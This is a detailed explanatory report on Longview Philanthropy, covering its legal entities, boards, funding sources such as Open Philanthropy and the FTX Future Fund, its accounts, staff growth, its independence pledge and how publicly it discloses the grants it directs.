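# Longview Philanthropy: funding, governance, structure and transparency

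## The legal entities behind Longview and who governs them

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants, aiming to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, mainly from advanced AI and nuclear weapons. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. Its staff look for organisations that could use money well, then either recommend a grant to a donor or pay one from a fund that Longview manages. They also hold invitation-only gatherings where philanthropists meet experts. According to Longview's *About* page, its donors range from first-time philanthropists to people who have given large sums for decades.

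Longview's finances involve two kinds of money that are easy to confuse. Operating money pays for Longview's own staff, offices and events. Money moved, which Longview calls money "directed", goes to other organisations, either as a grant from a Longview fund or as a donation made on Longview's advice. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of more than $15 million to Longview for operating money. *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) states that the grant was "to support its operational costs". Money moved can be harder to trace because a donor who takes Longview's advice may pay the recipient directly, in which case the sum never enters Longview's accounts.

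The name "Longview Philanthropy" refers to two legal entities. Longview Inc. Ltd is a British not-for-profit company, and Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. is an American charity. Neither was very active before 2024.

### Leaving Effective Ventures

Until February 2024, Longview was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American. They housed many organisations in the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Under this arrangement, known as fiscal sponsorship, the host charity receives a project's donations and is legally responsible for it, while the project's own leaders run it from day to day. The host's trustees held legal authority over Longview during this period. In early 2023 they adopted a formal scheme setting out which powers they delegated to project leaders, according to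 Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024).

Effective Ventures' US entity also hosted Longview. The Good Ventures Foundation gave that entity $386,128 in 2024 for Longview's general support, according to Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* page.

Longview's leaders set up a separate company well before they left Effective Ventures. Cargill and Simran Dhaliwal, now the chief executive, became the first directors of Longview Inc. Ltd when it was incorporated on 26 October 2022. The following month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had funded Effective Ventures, went bankrupt. A year later the British trustees decided to move every project into new independent bodies, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June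 2023* (2023). The company is older than both events, so neither can have been the reason for setting it up.

FTX's collapse affected Longview through its host, Effective Ventures. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures' British charity in December 2022. Longview left the charity fourteen months later, while the inquiry was still open. The Commission reported in May 2024 that the trustees had acted diligently and met their legal duties. Effective Ventures' British and American charities both settled with the FTX estate. According to a comment under habryka's *Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a court document shows that the projects behind the American settlement were mostly the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. The comment is a forum user's summary of the filing and gives no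 figure for Longview.

The separation took effect on 1 February 2024, before those of several other projects, including Giving What We Can and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Until then the UK company had been almost a shell company. The growth figures in Endole's *Longview INC. Ltd*, a commercial digest of company filings, imply total assets of little more than £100 at the end of 2023 and £10.83 million a year later. The US body dates from 2023, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as tax-exempt in February 2024, according to GetHoldings' *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* page.

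### What each body must file

A company limited by guarantee has no shares. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails, and they have the votes that shareholders would have in other companies, including the power to remove directors. Each year the company must send Companies House, the UK's company register, its accounts and a statement confirming its details. It must also report any change to its directors or its "persons with significant control", broadly anyone with more than a quarter of the votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or comparable influence.

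Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* contained only six documents in July 2024, twenty months after incorporation. The only accounts among them were the abbreviated kind that very small companies may file. The law does not require such a company to publish its donors or grants.

Whether the UK body is also a charity matters because registered charities publish more. Longview calls it a "not-for-profit company limited by guarantee" and gives a company number but no charity number, while Effective Ventures prints both on its accounts. "Not-for-profit" describes what a company does with any surplus and does not make it a charity. The Charity Commission's register is the authority on charitable status, and unless the company is listed there, only the American body should be called a charity. The public already gets less detail now that Longview has left Effective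 Ventures. Effective Ventures' last full report on Longview's work was part of 45 pages of audited accounts that included a narrative from the trustees, while the UK company's 2024 accounts are nine pages long.

The American body, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., has heavier duties. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charitable organisations from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, these organisations may not distribute profits or back candidates for office, and they may lobby only within limits. A "public charity" is a 501(c)(3) organisation that draws broad public support, unlike a private foundation, which typically depends on one family or company. Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. must file a Form 990 every year and give a copy to anyone who asks. The form covers income, spending, directors, the best-paid staff and the larger grants to US organisations, but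 the public copy omits donors' names.

### From separate organisations to parent and subsidiary

Longview has published two incompatible accounts of how its two legal entities relate. In both April 2025 and April 2026, its web page *Organisational Structure* called them "separate and independent organisations, each entity solely responsible for its activities" and named the directors on both boards. By 23 November 2026, Longview had rewritten the page as *Organizational Structure*, which calls the UK company a "subsidiary" of the US charity and no longer names the directors.

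One search index dates the newer wording to April 2024, which cannot be right, because the footer of Longview Philanthropy's *Contact* page still had the older wording, "separate entities that collaborate closely", in March 2026. The US charity also reported no related organisation in its Form 990 for 2024, the latest of its returns on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings.

So Longview changed its public description between April and November 2026. The legal change is harder to date, because a US parent can take over a British company of this type without appearing on the register of controllers. A company has to name a controlling organisation on that register only if the organisation is subject to certain disclosure rules, and a US charity ordinarily is not.

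The register shows that Cargill ceased to be a person with significant control on 29 November 2024 and Dhaliwal on 27 March 2025, and that the company then filed a statement in place of a named controller. If its four directors at the time were also its four members, each would have held exactly a quarter of the votes, just short of the threshold. When one of the four left in May 2026, the other three would each have held a third and had to register. But CorpSignals' *Longview Inc. Ltd*, another digest of company filings, showed three directors and no controllers in early June. A US parent already in place would explain that, as would late paperwork or a membership that never matched the board. The change most likely happened in 2026, but it could have happened as early as March 2025, in which case Longview's website was wrong for a year. The US charity's returns for 2025 and 2026 should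 settle the date, since a charity must list its subsidiaries there.

When the two bodies were independent, the American directors had no formal say over the British company, whose members could keep or replace its board. A parent usually controls a company without shares by holding most of the members' votes or the right to appoint most of the directors. Longview has not published which applies, but either would let the American board replace the British one. The British directors still owe their legal duties to their own company.

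Accounts may change as well. Effective Ventures went through the reverse of this change. Its British charity was the sole member of the American one, and published joint accounts for the two, until that link ended in December 2022. If Longview's US charity now consolidates its accounts in the same way, readers will see both bodies' finances in one place for the first time.

### The two boards

Until late 2024, only the people who ran the UK company supervised it. Companies House's *People for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* listed two directors in June 2024, Cargill (then president) and Dhaliwal (the chief executive). Both boards added outside members within about a month of each other at the end of that year.

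| Director | Body | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalie Cargill | UK company | 26 October 2022 | 29 November 2024 |
| Simran Dhaliwal | UK company | 26 October 2022 | |
| Peter McIntyre | UK company | 28 November 2024 | |
| Richard Parr | UK company | 28 November 2024 | |
| Jona Glade | UK company | 28 November 2024 | 14 May 2026 |
| Ben Millwood | US charity | December 2024 | |
| Justin Rockefeller | US charity | December 2024 | |
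| Tyler Whitmer | US charity | December 2024 | |

Between Cargill's departure and 27 March 2025, Dhaliwal was the UK company's only registered controller as well as its chief executive. UK law gives a company fourteen days to report a change of director, but Longview did not report the changes of November 2024 until 27 March 2025. It did not report until September 2025 that Dhaliwal's control had ended in March. As a result, the official register showed the wrong board or the wrong controllers for much of that period.

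Dhaliwal, the chief executive, remains a director and so sits on the board that oversees the chief executive's work. This is common in ordinary companies, but charities in England generally need specific authority to pay a trustee, which is one practical reason the UK body's status matters. Glade's departure leaves three directors, so McIntyre and Parr must agree to outvote Dhaliwal.

The American board has no executives. In the 2024 return, Longview reported that all three directors were independent, unpaid and worked about an hour a week each. The tax definition of "independent" excludes paid staff and people with sizeable business dealings with the charity, but not donors. Rockefeller also funds Longview's operations, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Longview Philanthropy*.

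Longview also reported that the US charity has no members, and that nobody outside the board elects directors or approves their decisions. In effect, the directors choose their own successors. This is common among American charities, but it matters more now that the charity is the parent and its three directors sit at the top of the whole structure. Their names come from the 2024 return and the April 2026 version of the structure page, which match. Longview no longer names the board on that page or on its *About* page, so a change since April could go unnoticed until the next tax return. The 2024 return gives December as the starting date of all three directors and lists no directors for the previous eleven months.

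### Outside roles and conflicts of interest

While chief executive of Longview, Dhaliwal also helped to control the Astralis Foundation, another UK company limited by guarantee. Dhaliwal became a director and a person with significant control of Astralis on 1 April 2025, five days after ceasing to be a registered controller of Longview's UK company. Dhaliwal gave up both positions on 25 May 2026, according to CorpSignals' *Astralis Foundation* page. Endole's *Astralis Foundation* page lists two other directors, Vilhelm Skoglund and Samuel Hargestam, both living in Sweden. Company filings would not normally reveal whether money or donors passed between the two organisations, and the overlap alone is no evidence that they did.

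McIntyre, one of the three outsiders who joined the UK board, is a director of Non-Trivial Ventures and was a director of a company called Non-Trivial, since dissolved. Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, was a project of Effective Ventures alongside Longview. Parr, a consultant, is a director of Alpenglow Group Limited and Deeper Analysis Ltd, neither of which has any evident tie to Longview's grants.

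The US charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Directors and officers disclose conflicts when they join, directors do so again every year, and whoever chairs each board meeting asks about conflicts relevant to its business. For 2024 the charity reported no grants to insiders or their relatives, though the question it answered may not cover a grant to a non-profit that a director merely leads. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because about two thirds of the charity's grant money that year went to three European recipients not named in the public data. Longview's structure pages contain no equivalent policy for the UK company.

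### Management, advisers and complaints

Cargill is also no longer president of the US charity. The 2024 return lists Cargill in that post, but by November 2026 Katie Hearsum, who oversees operations, held it. The Effective Altruism Forum's page still listed Cargill as president in March 2026, which suggests a handover later that year, although such pages are often out of date. Longview now lists Cargill only as its founder. Dhaliwal, as chief executive, coordinates research, grantmaking and advice to donors. Olivia Boeree, the chief communications officer, left in November 2024, the same month Cargill left the UK board.

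Longview also has an advisory board, the only board it now names on its *About* page. The members are Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation; Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist; and Taryn Jensen, relationship lead at the Giving Pledge, a campaign that asks billionaires to promise to give away most of their wealth. None of them is a director of either body, though a visitor to the site could easily think they are in charge. Advisers of this kind have no vote and no legal duty to supervise anyone. Longview also lists the Giving Pledge as a partner and reports having introduced three donors who went on to sign the pledge.

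Longview Philanthropy's *Feedback* page, as it stood in January 2026, lists three routes for complaints. The simplest is to email a general address. Ruth Wallis, the people operations manager, reads these messages, and any colleague may see them unless the sender asks otherwise. Another is an anonymous web form, through which Longview promises not to collect IP addresses or cookies. Longview cannot reply to a form submission unless the sender leaves contact details.

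Longview uses EthicsPoint, an outside incident-reporting service, to receive reports of possible breaches of ethical or professional standards by staff, contractors or grantees. EthicsPoint keeps complainants anonymous while letting them exchange messages with Longview's team. The anonymity helps because, as Longview acknowledges on the page, people who depend on a funder hesitate to criticise it. But only the intake is independent, since the reports go to Longview staff who have no part in the matter. Longview names no director or outside body to handle a complaint about the chief executive. A complainant who distrusts all three routes can write to the IRS or a state attorney general about the US charity. The UK company has no comparable regulator unless it is a charity.

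## Who pays for Longview's staff and operations

Longview charges donors nothing for its advice, and other backers pay for its staff. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Longview Philanthropy* describes all its services as "at no cost", including a full programme of briefings, residential summits, checks on grantees and assessments of impact for major donors. In 2024, a page of the same name from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, described everything Longview offers as "free, independent". Longview no longer advertises this as clearly. Its home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, in August 2026 and its *About* page that November mentioned neither fees nor free services, though nothing suggests that Longview has begun to charge.

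Longview relies on funders rather than client fees to cover its operating costs, so a donor taking its advice has reason to ask who those funders are and whether they have a say in what it recommends.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy is the only current backer whose contributions are public. In November 2025, its database listed ten grants to Longview, totaling $22,251,590.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
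|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Nuclear security grantmaking, over two years | $500,000 |
| Between April 2022 and January 2023 | Event on far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light | $60,000 |
| January 2023 | Kacper Kowalczyk's philosophy research | $74,557 |
| 2023 | Scoping work for a film | $57,500 |
| 2023 | Support for Richard Chappell, a philosopher | $47,500 |
| 2023 | Second far-UVC event | $165,000 |
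| 2023 | AI policy work with the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries | $770,076 |
| December 2023 | General support (four grants) | $4,020,258 |
| Between December 2023 and October 2024 | Free education on effective giving (two grants) | $595,426 |
| October 2024 | General support | $15,961,273 |

The approximate dates are inferred from the order of the database, which runs from newest to oldest wherever the dates are known.

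General support, all of it operating money, accounts for just under $20 million, or 90% of the total. Among the smaller grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, the first supported the work of one grantmaker, Carl Robichaud, who still leads Longview's nuclear programme. Others paid for work by people outside the core team. A grant for Kacper Kowalczyk's research was originally £60,044, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Research Support for Kacper Kowalczyk*. The OECD grant, originally €720,000, was for a joint project on policies to reduce existential risk from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — AI Policy Development at the OECD*.

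Open Philanthropy also revised its largest entries after publishing them. It originally gave the October 2024 grant as $15,162,840 and later added almost $800,000. The December 2023 entry also grew, from what was apparently an earlier version covering three grants worth $3,286,363. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, gives the present total for four grants and notes that the amount changed in August 2024. A separate description of a single £900,000 grant for operational costs, then worth about $1.14 million, is probably an even earlier version, so adding it to the total could count the same money twice. Because of these revisions, some of the money in an entry may have been agreed months after its date, which marks the first award.

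The database contained no grant to Longview after October 2024, although more than a year had passed. No later grant under the name Coefficient Giving is known. Longview may have been covering its costs from the large 2024 grant, or a newer grant may not have been published yet.

### The FTX Future Fund's $15 million

Open Philanthropy first gave Longview general support in December 2023, thirteen months after FTX went bankrupt. Before that, Longview's largest known award came from the FTX Future Fund, a programme of FTX's foundation that made grants to benefit the long-term future. Fortune (2022) put the award at $15 million, almost a tenth of the $160 million the fund said it had awarded by September 2022.

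At least part of this was probably for Longview to give away. Harris (2022) wrote in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* that the programme's two leaders would make up to $10 million in grants at first. Longview had already committed a $1.6 million grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute. In December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, an update to the post replaced the $10 million with a budget "to be determined as we seek new funders". The timing suggests that Longview had been counting on the Future Fund for much of that budget.

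FTX may never have paid the full $15 million. An older version of the forum's *Longview Philanthropy* page said that Longview "has received" the whole sum as of July 2022, but cited only the Future Fund's own list of awards. Effective Ventures, then Longview's legal host, announced in late 2023 that its two charities had received $26,786,503 from FTX during 2022 for all their projects. By Fortune's figures, the Future Fund's awards to Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism alone total $28.9 million. FTX therefore cannot have paid both in full through Effective Ventures, and the shortfall is larger once other projects' shares are subtracted. Some of the money could have been paid by another route.

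Effective Ventures repaid the FTX estate an amount equal to all it received from FTX in 2022. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission passage quoted in habryka's forum thread. The American charity agreed to pay more than $22.5 million, as Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. FTX's creditors therefore got back a sum equal to whatever part of Longview's award reached Effective Ventures that year.

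Longview's own budget may not have borne the cost. Effective Ventures said that all the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew of this use and supported it. It did not name those donors or break down the repayment by project. If Longview had already spent some of its FTX money, another donor may have covered the difference.

### The private backers

Longview's other operating money comes from individuals and foundations. The forum's *Longview Philanthropy* page lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert alongside Open Philanthropy, as well as "several private philanthropists and foundations" that it does not identify. The amounts these other donors gave are not public.

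In July 2022 the page listed $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, with a reference for each. A later rewrite removed both sums and added the list of names, which identifies five private backers but gives no sense of how much each funder mattered. Some of the missing amounts may still be recoverable, because American private foundations must list their grants in their public tax returns.

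### What the accounts contain

Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. reported revenue of $10,007,719 and expenses of $3,269,897 in its Form 990 for 2024. It ended the year with net assets of $6,737,466, almost exactly the difference between the two, so it began the year with practically nothing. Those assets would cover about two years of spending at the 2024 rate.

A surplus of that size is less remarkable than it looks, because American accounting rules generally count a grant as income once the funder has firmly promised it, even if the money is meant for later years. A charity that wins a multi-year grant can therefore report a very large surplus in the first year and deficits afterwards, without any change in its real financial position.

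The $3.27 million in expenses includes the charity's grants as well as its running costs. An AI-written summary on Impala, a database of grantmakers, lists $455,100 in grants to five recipients in 2024, which would put running costs at about $2.8 million. But that figure may cover only American recipients. About two thirds of the charity's grant money went to Europe, so total grants would then be nearer $1.4 million and running costs about $1.9 million.

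The UK company, Longview Inc. Ltd, had £10.72 million in cash at the end of 2024 and 11 employees, but its liabilities were almost as large as its assets. A non-profit can be in this position simply because it received money early, though in an ordinary business it would be a warning sign. If a funder attaches conditions to a grant and pays it in advance, the company may have to record the money as a liability, called deferred income, until it has done the work. The same kind of grant could therefore appear as a surplus in the US accounts and a liability in the UK accounts.

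Deferred income is the most likely explanation, but the company might instead have been holding money it had promised to grantees, or it might have owed money to the American charity. The totals fit all three explanations. In any case, the company was not free to spend the £10.72 million as it liked, because almost nothing would have been left after it met its liabilities.

The two bodies' accounts also suggest that Open Philanthropy was not the only large source of money. The UK company's cash was worth about $13.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. Adding the American charity's net assets gives about $20 million, roughly as much as all the general support Open Philanthropy has given, and Longview had already spent part of that support. Unless one body owed the other a large sum, which would count the same money twice, other donors must have contributed several million dollars. Some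 of this money may have been for grants, for example through the private Frontier AI Fund, which Longview launched in the last quarter of 2024. The two balance sheets therefore probably overstate Longview's operating reserves.

The 2025 filings should help distinguish between these explanations. The UK company had until the end of September 2026 to file its accounts, and the American charity could delay its return until mid-November. If the UK liability was deferred income for operating costs, it should shrink gradually as Longview pays salaries and rent. If it was grant money, it should fall in larger steps as Longview pays it out to other organisations.

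### Staff growth

Longview has hired quickly since the October 2024 grant, most visibly in AI. In early 2025 it had two people making AI grants. By the end of that year it had six, along with four making nuclear grants. On 30 November 2026 its *About* page listed ten people in the AI programme, including its chief of staff, and still four in the nuclear programme.

The same page listed 35 staff, not counting Natalie Cargill, the founder. Nine worked on advice to donors and ten on operations, and the other two were the chief executive and their chief of staff. Four weeks earlier the page had listed 36. The UK company's 2024 accounts list 11 employees, but that figure leaves out everyone the American charity employed, so it is a poor starting point for measuring growth.

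Longview does not publish the cost of this team. If each person costs $200,000 a year, including pay, taxes, offices and travel, 35 people would cost roughly $7 million a year. The October 2024 grant would cover that for a little over two years. It would last longer than that because the team used to be smaller and private backers also contribute. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant gives no end date, but Longview probably faces a large decision about renewal within the next few years, when far more salaries will depend on it than in 2024.

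### Longview's claim to independence

Longview added a statement headed "Independence" to its *About* page between 24 and 30 November 2026. In it, Longview rules out donations from companies and industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work, including the companies that build the most advanced AI. It also refuses money from those companies' founders and board members, and from foundations they control. Longview also promises that donors "cannot direct or approve our grant evaluations or choice of focus areas."

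The ban on industry money is the firmer commitment because it specifies the kinds of donor it excludes. It also means forgoing potentially large donations, since founders of AI companies are among the richest people with an interest in AI safety. But the ban does not cover employees of AI companies, or investors who neither founded a company nor sit on its board. This matters because Longview seeks donors in the technology industry. In February 2025 it held a session for employees of an unnamed tech company. The ban also applies only to donations that Longview accepts, so Longview could presumably still advise an AI founder who then gave money directly to grantees.

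The promise about donors is harder to check. It rules out formal control, such as a veto over a recommendation, but a funder can affect an organisation without such control. The nuclear programme's budget went from as much as $10 million to an unknown figure within weeks of FTX's collapse, although nobody at FTX had told Longview to cut it. Staff who know that one funder pays many of their salaries may also avoid recommending work that would embarrass it, even if nobody tells them to.

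Open Philanthropy's known grants to Longview total more than $22 million, and no amount has been published for any other current backer. Its exact share of Longview's budget is unknown because neither the private contributions nor the combined income of Longview's two entities is public. If Open Philanthropy stopped its general support, Longview would probably have to cut staff or find another very large backer.

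There are good reasons to doubt that Open Philanthropy wants to steer Longview's individual recommendations. It can fund any project it likes directly, so it gains little by paying Longview to persuade others to do so. Longview can add money from donors whom Open Philanthropy does not control. Longview also says it looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, or that need a different kind of donor. It launched its nuclear programme in December 2021, four months before Open Philanthropy's grant for it, so Longview made at least that choice before it received the grant.

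Shared judgement is a more plausible problem than interference. Open Philanthropy made most of these grants under a programme to build the community working on global catastrophic risks, and it presumably supports Longview because it broadly agrees with Longview's priorities. A donor who asks Longview for a second opinion on Open Philanthropy's views may therefore hear much the same views. More operating money from funders with different priorities might change that, but a rule against interference would not.

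Justin Rockefeller is both a backer and, at least as of April 2026, a director of the American parent charity, which raises a more direct difficulty. A charity's board normally has the final say over its strategy, budget and who runs it. Read literally, the promise that donors cannot direct or approve the choice of focus areas conflicts with a donor having one of the board's three votes.

The two could be reconciled. Rockefeller might abstain from such decisions, or might have stopped giving or left the board since April. The board might leave the choice of focus areas entirely to staff. Longview may also mean only that a donation buys no special rights, and that Rockefeller votes like any other director. Many charities legally have donors on their boards. But Longview's statement does not mention donors who are also directors, and Longview has not published how much Rockefeller gives. The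 overlap would be nearly harmless if the annual gift were small, but if Rockefeller paid for a substantial part of the budget, the other two directors would find it harder to outvote someone whose money the charity needed.

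## What Longview discloses about its donors and the money it moves

Donors who take Longview's advice can give to a fund open to anyone, to a private fund, or directly to the recipient. Those who give directly may use their own money, a family foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity that holds the money and pays it out on the donor's advice). The route largely determines what outsiders can learn about the gift.

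| Route | Recipient and amount | Longview's reasoning | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | In the fund's published reports | Summary in the same reports | Private |
| Private fund | In Longview's US tax return, if its US charity pays an American recipient | Only for donors | Private |
| Direct gift from a US private foundation | In the foundation's tax return | Only for the donor | Foundation public, link to Longview private |
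| Direct gift from a US donor-advised fund | In the tax return of the charity holding the account | Only for the donor | Private |
| Direct personal gift | Private unless someone announces it | Only for the donor | Private |

### The Emerging Challenges Fund

The fullest public record covers the Emerging Challenges Fund, which began in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and accepted donations of any size. According to a copy of the fund's page on Granted AI, a grant-search site, donations made through Giving What We Can's website legally went to that organisation, which paid them out on Longview's recommendation.

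The fund published the recipients, purposes and amounts of its grants. In August 2023, for example, the Longtermism Fund (2023) announced $110,000 for research at Harvard University into the inner workings of AI models and $220,000 for an AI-testing project at the Alignment Research Center. For 2024, Longview Philanthropy listed grants worth about $1.29 million. More than half, $733,000, went to six European civil society organisations helping to draft a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The Council on Strategic Risks received $210,000, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $150,000 each, and Pacific Forum $50,000. Longview also reported the results of eight grants from 2023.

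Even these lists omit some money. Longview put an asterisk beside projects that its "partners" had also funded on its recommendation, but its summary did not identify the partners. The amounts listed seem to cover only the fund's own share. The Harvard grant appears as $110,000 in both the 2023 and 2024 lists, although by 2024 Longview had marked it as having received additional funding.

The 2025 report describes six grants. The policy grants supported work on AI governance in the United States and Europe, including training people for government jobs and holding US–China discussions on AI and arms control. The research grants paid for work on what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up biological misuse, and how rapid AI progress might affect society. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), a November forum post, Longview Philanthropy said that 2,171 donors had contributed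 $1.5 million that year.

Longview has since closed the fund to donors. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 qualified for a last round of grants, which Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* places in late 2026. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million when Longview announced the closure. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview's "comparative advantage lies in advising major donors." Longview also promised a final grant report before the end of the year.

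The fund's reports were not a representative sample of Longview's work. Longview chose projects for the fund partly because they had a clear public case that would appeal to many kinds of donor, so its most sensitive or speculative grants were probably made outside the fund. The $1.5 million contributed in 2025 was also only about 3% of the money Longview said it had directed that year.

### The private funds

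Donors giving more than $100,000 can give to the Frontier AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The nuclear fund is hard to classify as public or private. Longview grouped it with the private funds in November 2025 but had called it public a year earlier, and Giving What We Can still offered it on its donation platform in 2026. Longview said in 2025 that reports on all three funds went straight to donors. In an older copy of its grantmaking page, it promised two reports a year, covering the grants, the reasons for them and programme news.

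Longview Philanthropy discloses more about its Frontier AI Fund than about its other private funds. According to the page *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The money supported research, engineering, communications, advocacy and efforts to bring more people into the field. The page does not name the recipients, and Longview offers its report on these grants only to potential donors of more than $100,000. A later copy of the page omits the amounts raised and paid but keeps the number of recipients.

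In January 2026, Longterm Wiki's page *Longview Philanthropy* gave a different figure for the money raised, $13 million, and cited Longview's own fund page. The period and the $11.1 million in payments are the same in both versions, so Longview probably revised the amount raised. It may have added pledges that it had first left out, or updated the total without changing the dates beside it. The wiki could also have copied the number wrongly. The fund would have had $8.9 million left to give away on the higher figure, but only $1.9 million on the lower one.

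Staff occasionally disclose more in conversation. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the Digital Sentience Fund, replied to a critic under the November 2025 post with a rough breakdown of the fund's recent grants and related advised donations. Freitas-Groff estimated that about half went to building the field, 40% to research, a little over 10% to work aimed at AI companies, and 10% to everything else. These shares add up to more than 100%, and Freitas-Groff gave no dollar amounts.

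Some private-fund grants become public through the US charity's tax return. The charity does not have to identify the fund in the return, which can appear more than a year after a grant.

### Gifts that donors make directly

Longview recommends a grant once at least two of its team members consider the opportunity exceptional, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. The donor then receives a written report with the main evidence for the grant, the best case against it, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking results. If the donor agrees, Longview helps arrange the payment, often from the donor's foundation or donor-advised fund. Longview does not routinely publish these reports. According to Giving What We Can's page *Longview Philanthropy*, many of Longview's recommendations "are not public".

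An American private foundation must list the recipient and amount of each grant in its tax return. Anyone can therefore find the grant, but the foundation does not have to mention that Longview suggested it.

Grants from a donor-advised fund are harder to trace to a donor. The donor takes a tax deduction when putting money into the account, and the charity that runs the account then legally owns the money. That charity reports the later grants as its own and need not disclose which account each one came from. A gift made directly from a person's bank account may leave no public record.

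These donations would not normally appear in Longview's accounts either. Its US charity spent $777,925 on advising donors in 2024 but reported no grants under that programme, according to the tax data on Siviq. The charity also reported no donor-advised funds of its own.

Longview does not publicly identify the donors it advises, though it sometimes describes them. Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors giving >$100k / year* mentions sessions for finance professionals and for a technology company's employees. Longview does not name the three donors who signed the Giving Pledge after it introduced them to the campaign, although the campaign publishes its signatories. Longview is somewhat more open about recipients. Its AI page names the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, as a grantee, according to Longterm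 Wiki, which gives no amount.

The US charity's 2024 return almost certainly reflects a single $300,000 gift from a private donor. To show that it has broad public support, a charity counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of its total support, while gifts from other public charities count in full. Longview's total support on Siviq was $10,007,719, which put the limit at $200,154, and it reported $99,846 above the limit. The limit and the excess add up to exactly $300,000.

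If Longview filled in the form correctly, no other private donor gave it more than about $200,000 that year. Much of the remaining $9.7 million therefore probably came from other public charities. One may have been Effective Ventures, passing on money it had held for Longview. Others may have run donor-advised funds, in which case the people behind the gifts would be hard to identify even from the confidential part of the return.

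### What "directed" means

Longview announced on 19 November 2025 that it had "directed over $50 million in 2025", supporting more than 50 projects through its public funds, private funds and advice. The full-year total was probably higher, since six weeks remained and many donors give in December.

Longterm Wiki also reports two cumulative figures, more than $140 million since 2018 and $89 million for reducing risks from AI. The first comes from Longview's announcement of its service for donors of more than $100,000, and the second from Longview's AI page. The wiki presents both as totals as of late 2025, but the announcement was probably several months older, because the latest event it mentions took place in February. If so, the $140 million leaves out much of the $50 million directed in 2025.

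The two figures add up to at most about $190 million by November 2025, but they may not measure the same thing. The wiki describes the $140 million as money Longview "directly influenced or moved", which is broader than "directed". Longview expected to direct more in 2026, but it gave no new total on its home page that August or its *About* page that November.

The 2025 figure includes both grants from Longview's funds and donations made on its advice. Longview has not explained how it counts less clear cases, such as a gift the donor had already planned before Longview recommended the charity, or a pledge of $3 million over three years. The gift could count in full or not at all, and the pledge could count as $1 million or $3 million.

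The total also differs from the amount of extra money recipients received because of Longview. According to Giving What We Can's page, when the Emerging Challenges Fund made a grant, larger funders often reduced their donations to the same organisation and used the money elsewhere. Longview considers what would happen without its recommendation when it investigates a grant, but it does not publish an estimate of how much of its total would have reached the same projects anyway.

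The same dollar can also appear in several organisations' totals. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund passed money to the Emerging Challenges Fund, so both could count the same donation. Open Philanthropy and Longview could both reasonably count the grant for the OECD project. A foundation that follows Longview's advice will list the resulting grant as its own. This isn't improper, but adding up different funders' totals would overstate how much money the field receives.

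### Comparing the $50 million with the tax return

Readers can partly check Longview's disclosures against its US charity's tax filings. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, lists 15 American grants from what appears to be the charity's return for 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $1,600,000 | General support |
| RAND Corporation | $1,300,000 | General support |
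| MATS Research | $1,052,000 | Training new AI safety researchers |
| Rethink Priorities | $403,983 | Research on AI systems |
| Foundation for Secure AI | $400,000 | General support |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | $338,000 | Nuclear policy working group |
| Neuromatch | $310,000 | Training new AI safety researchers |
| University of Pennsylvania | $240,000 | Neuroscientific methods for assessing AI |
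| Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $173,000 | General support |
| Panoplia Laboratories | $97,000 | Studies to inform biotechnology governance |
| University of Chicago | $93,500 | Student fellowship on nuclear risk |
| Princeton University | $70,000 | Physicists Coalition |
| Future Tech Insights | $50,000 | General support |
| Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship | $50,000 | One fellow's training |
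| Center for Responsible Innovation | $10,000 | General support |

These grants total $6,187,483, about 12% of $50 million. Kindora dates them 2026, but its dates seem to run a year ahead, since it lists the five American grants from the 2024 return under 2025.

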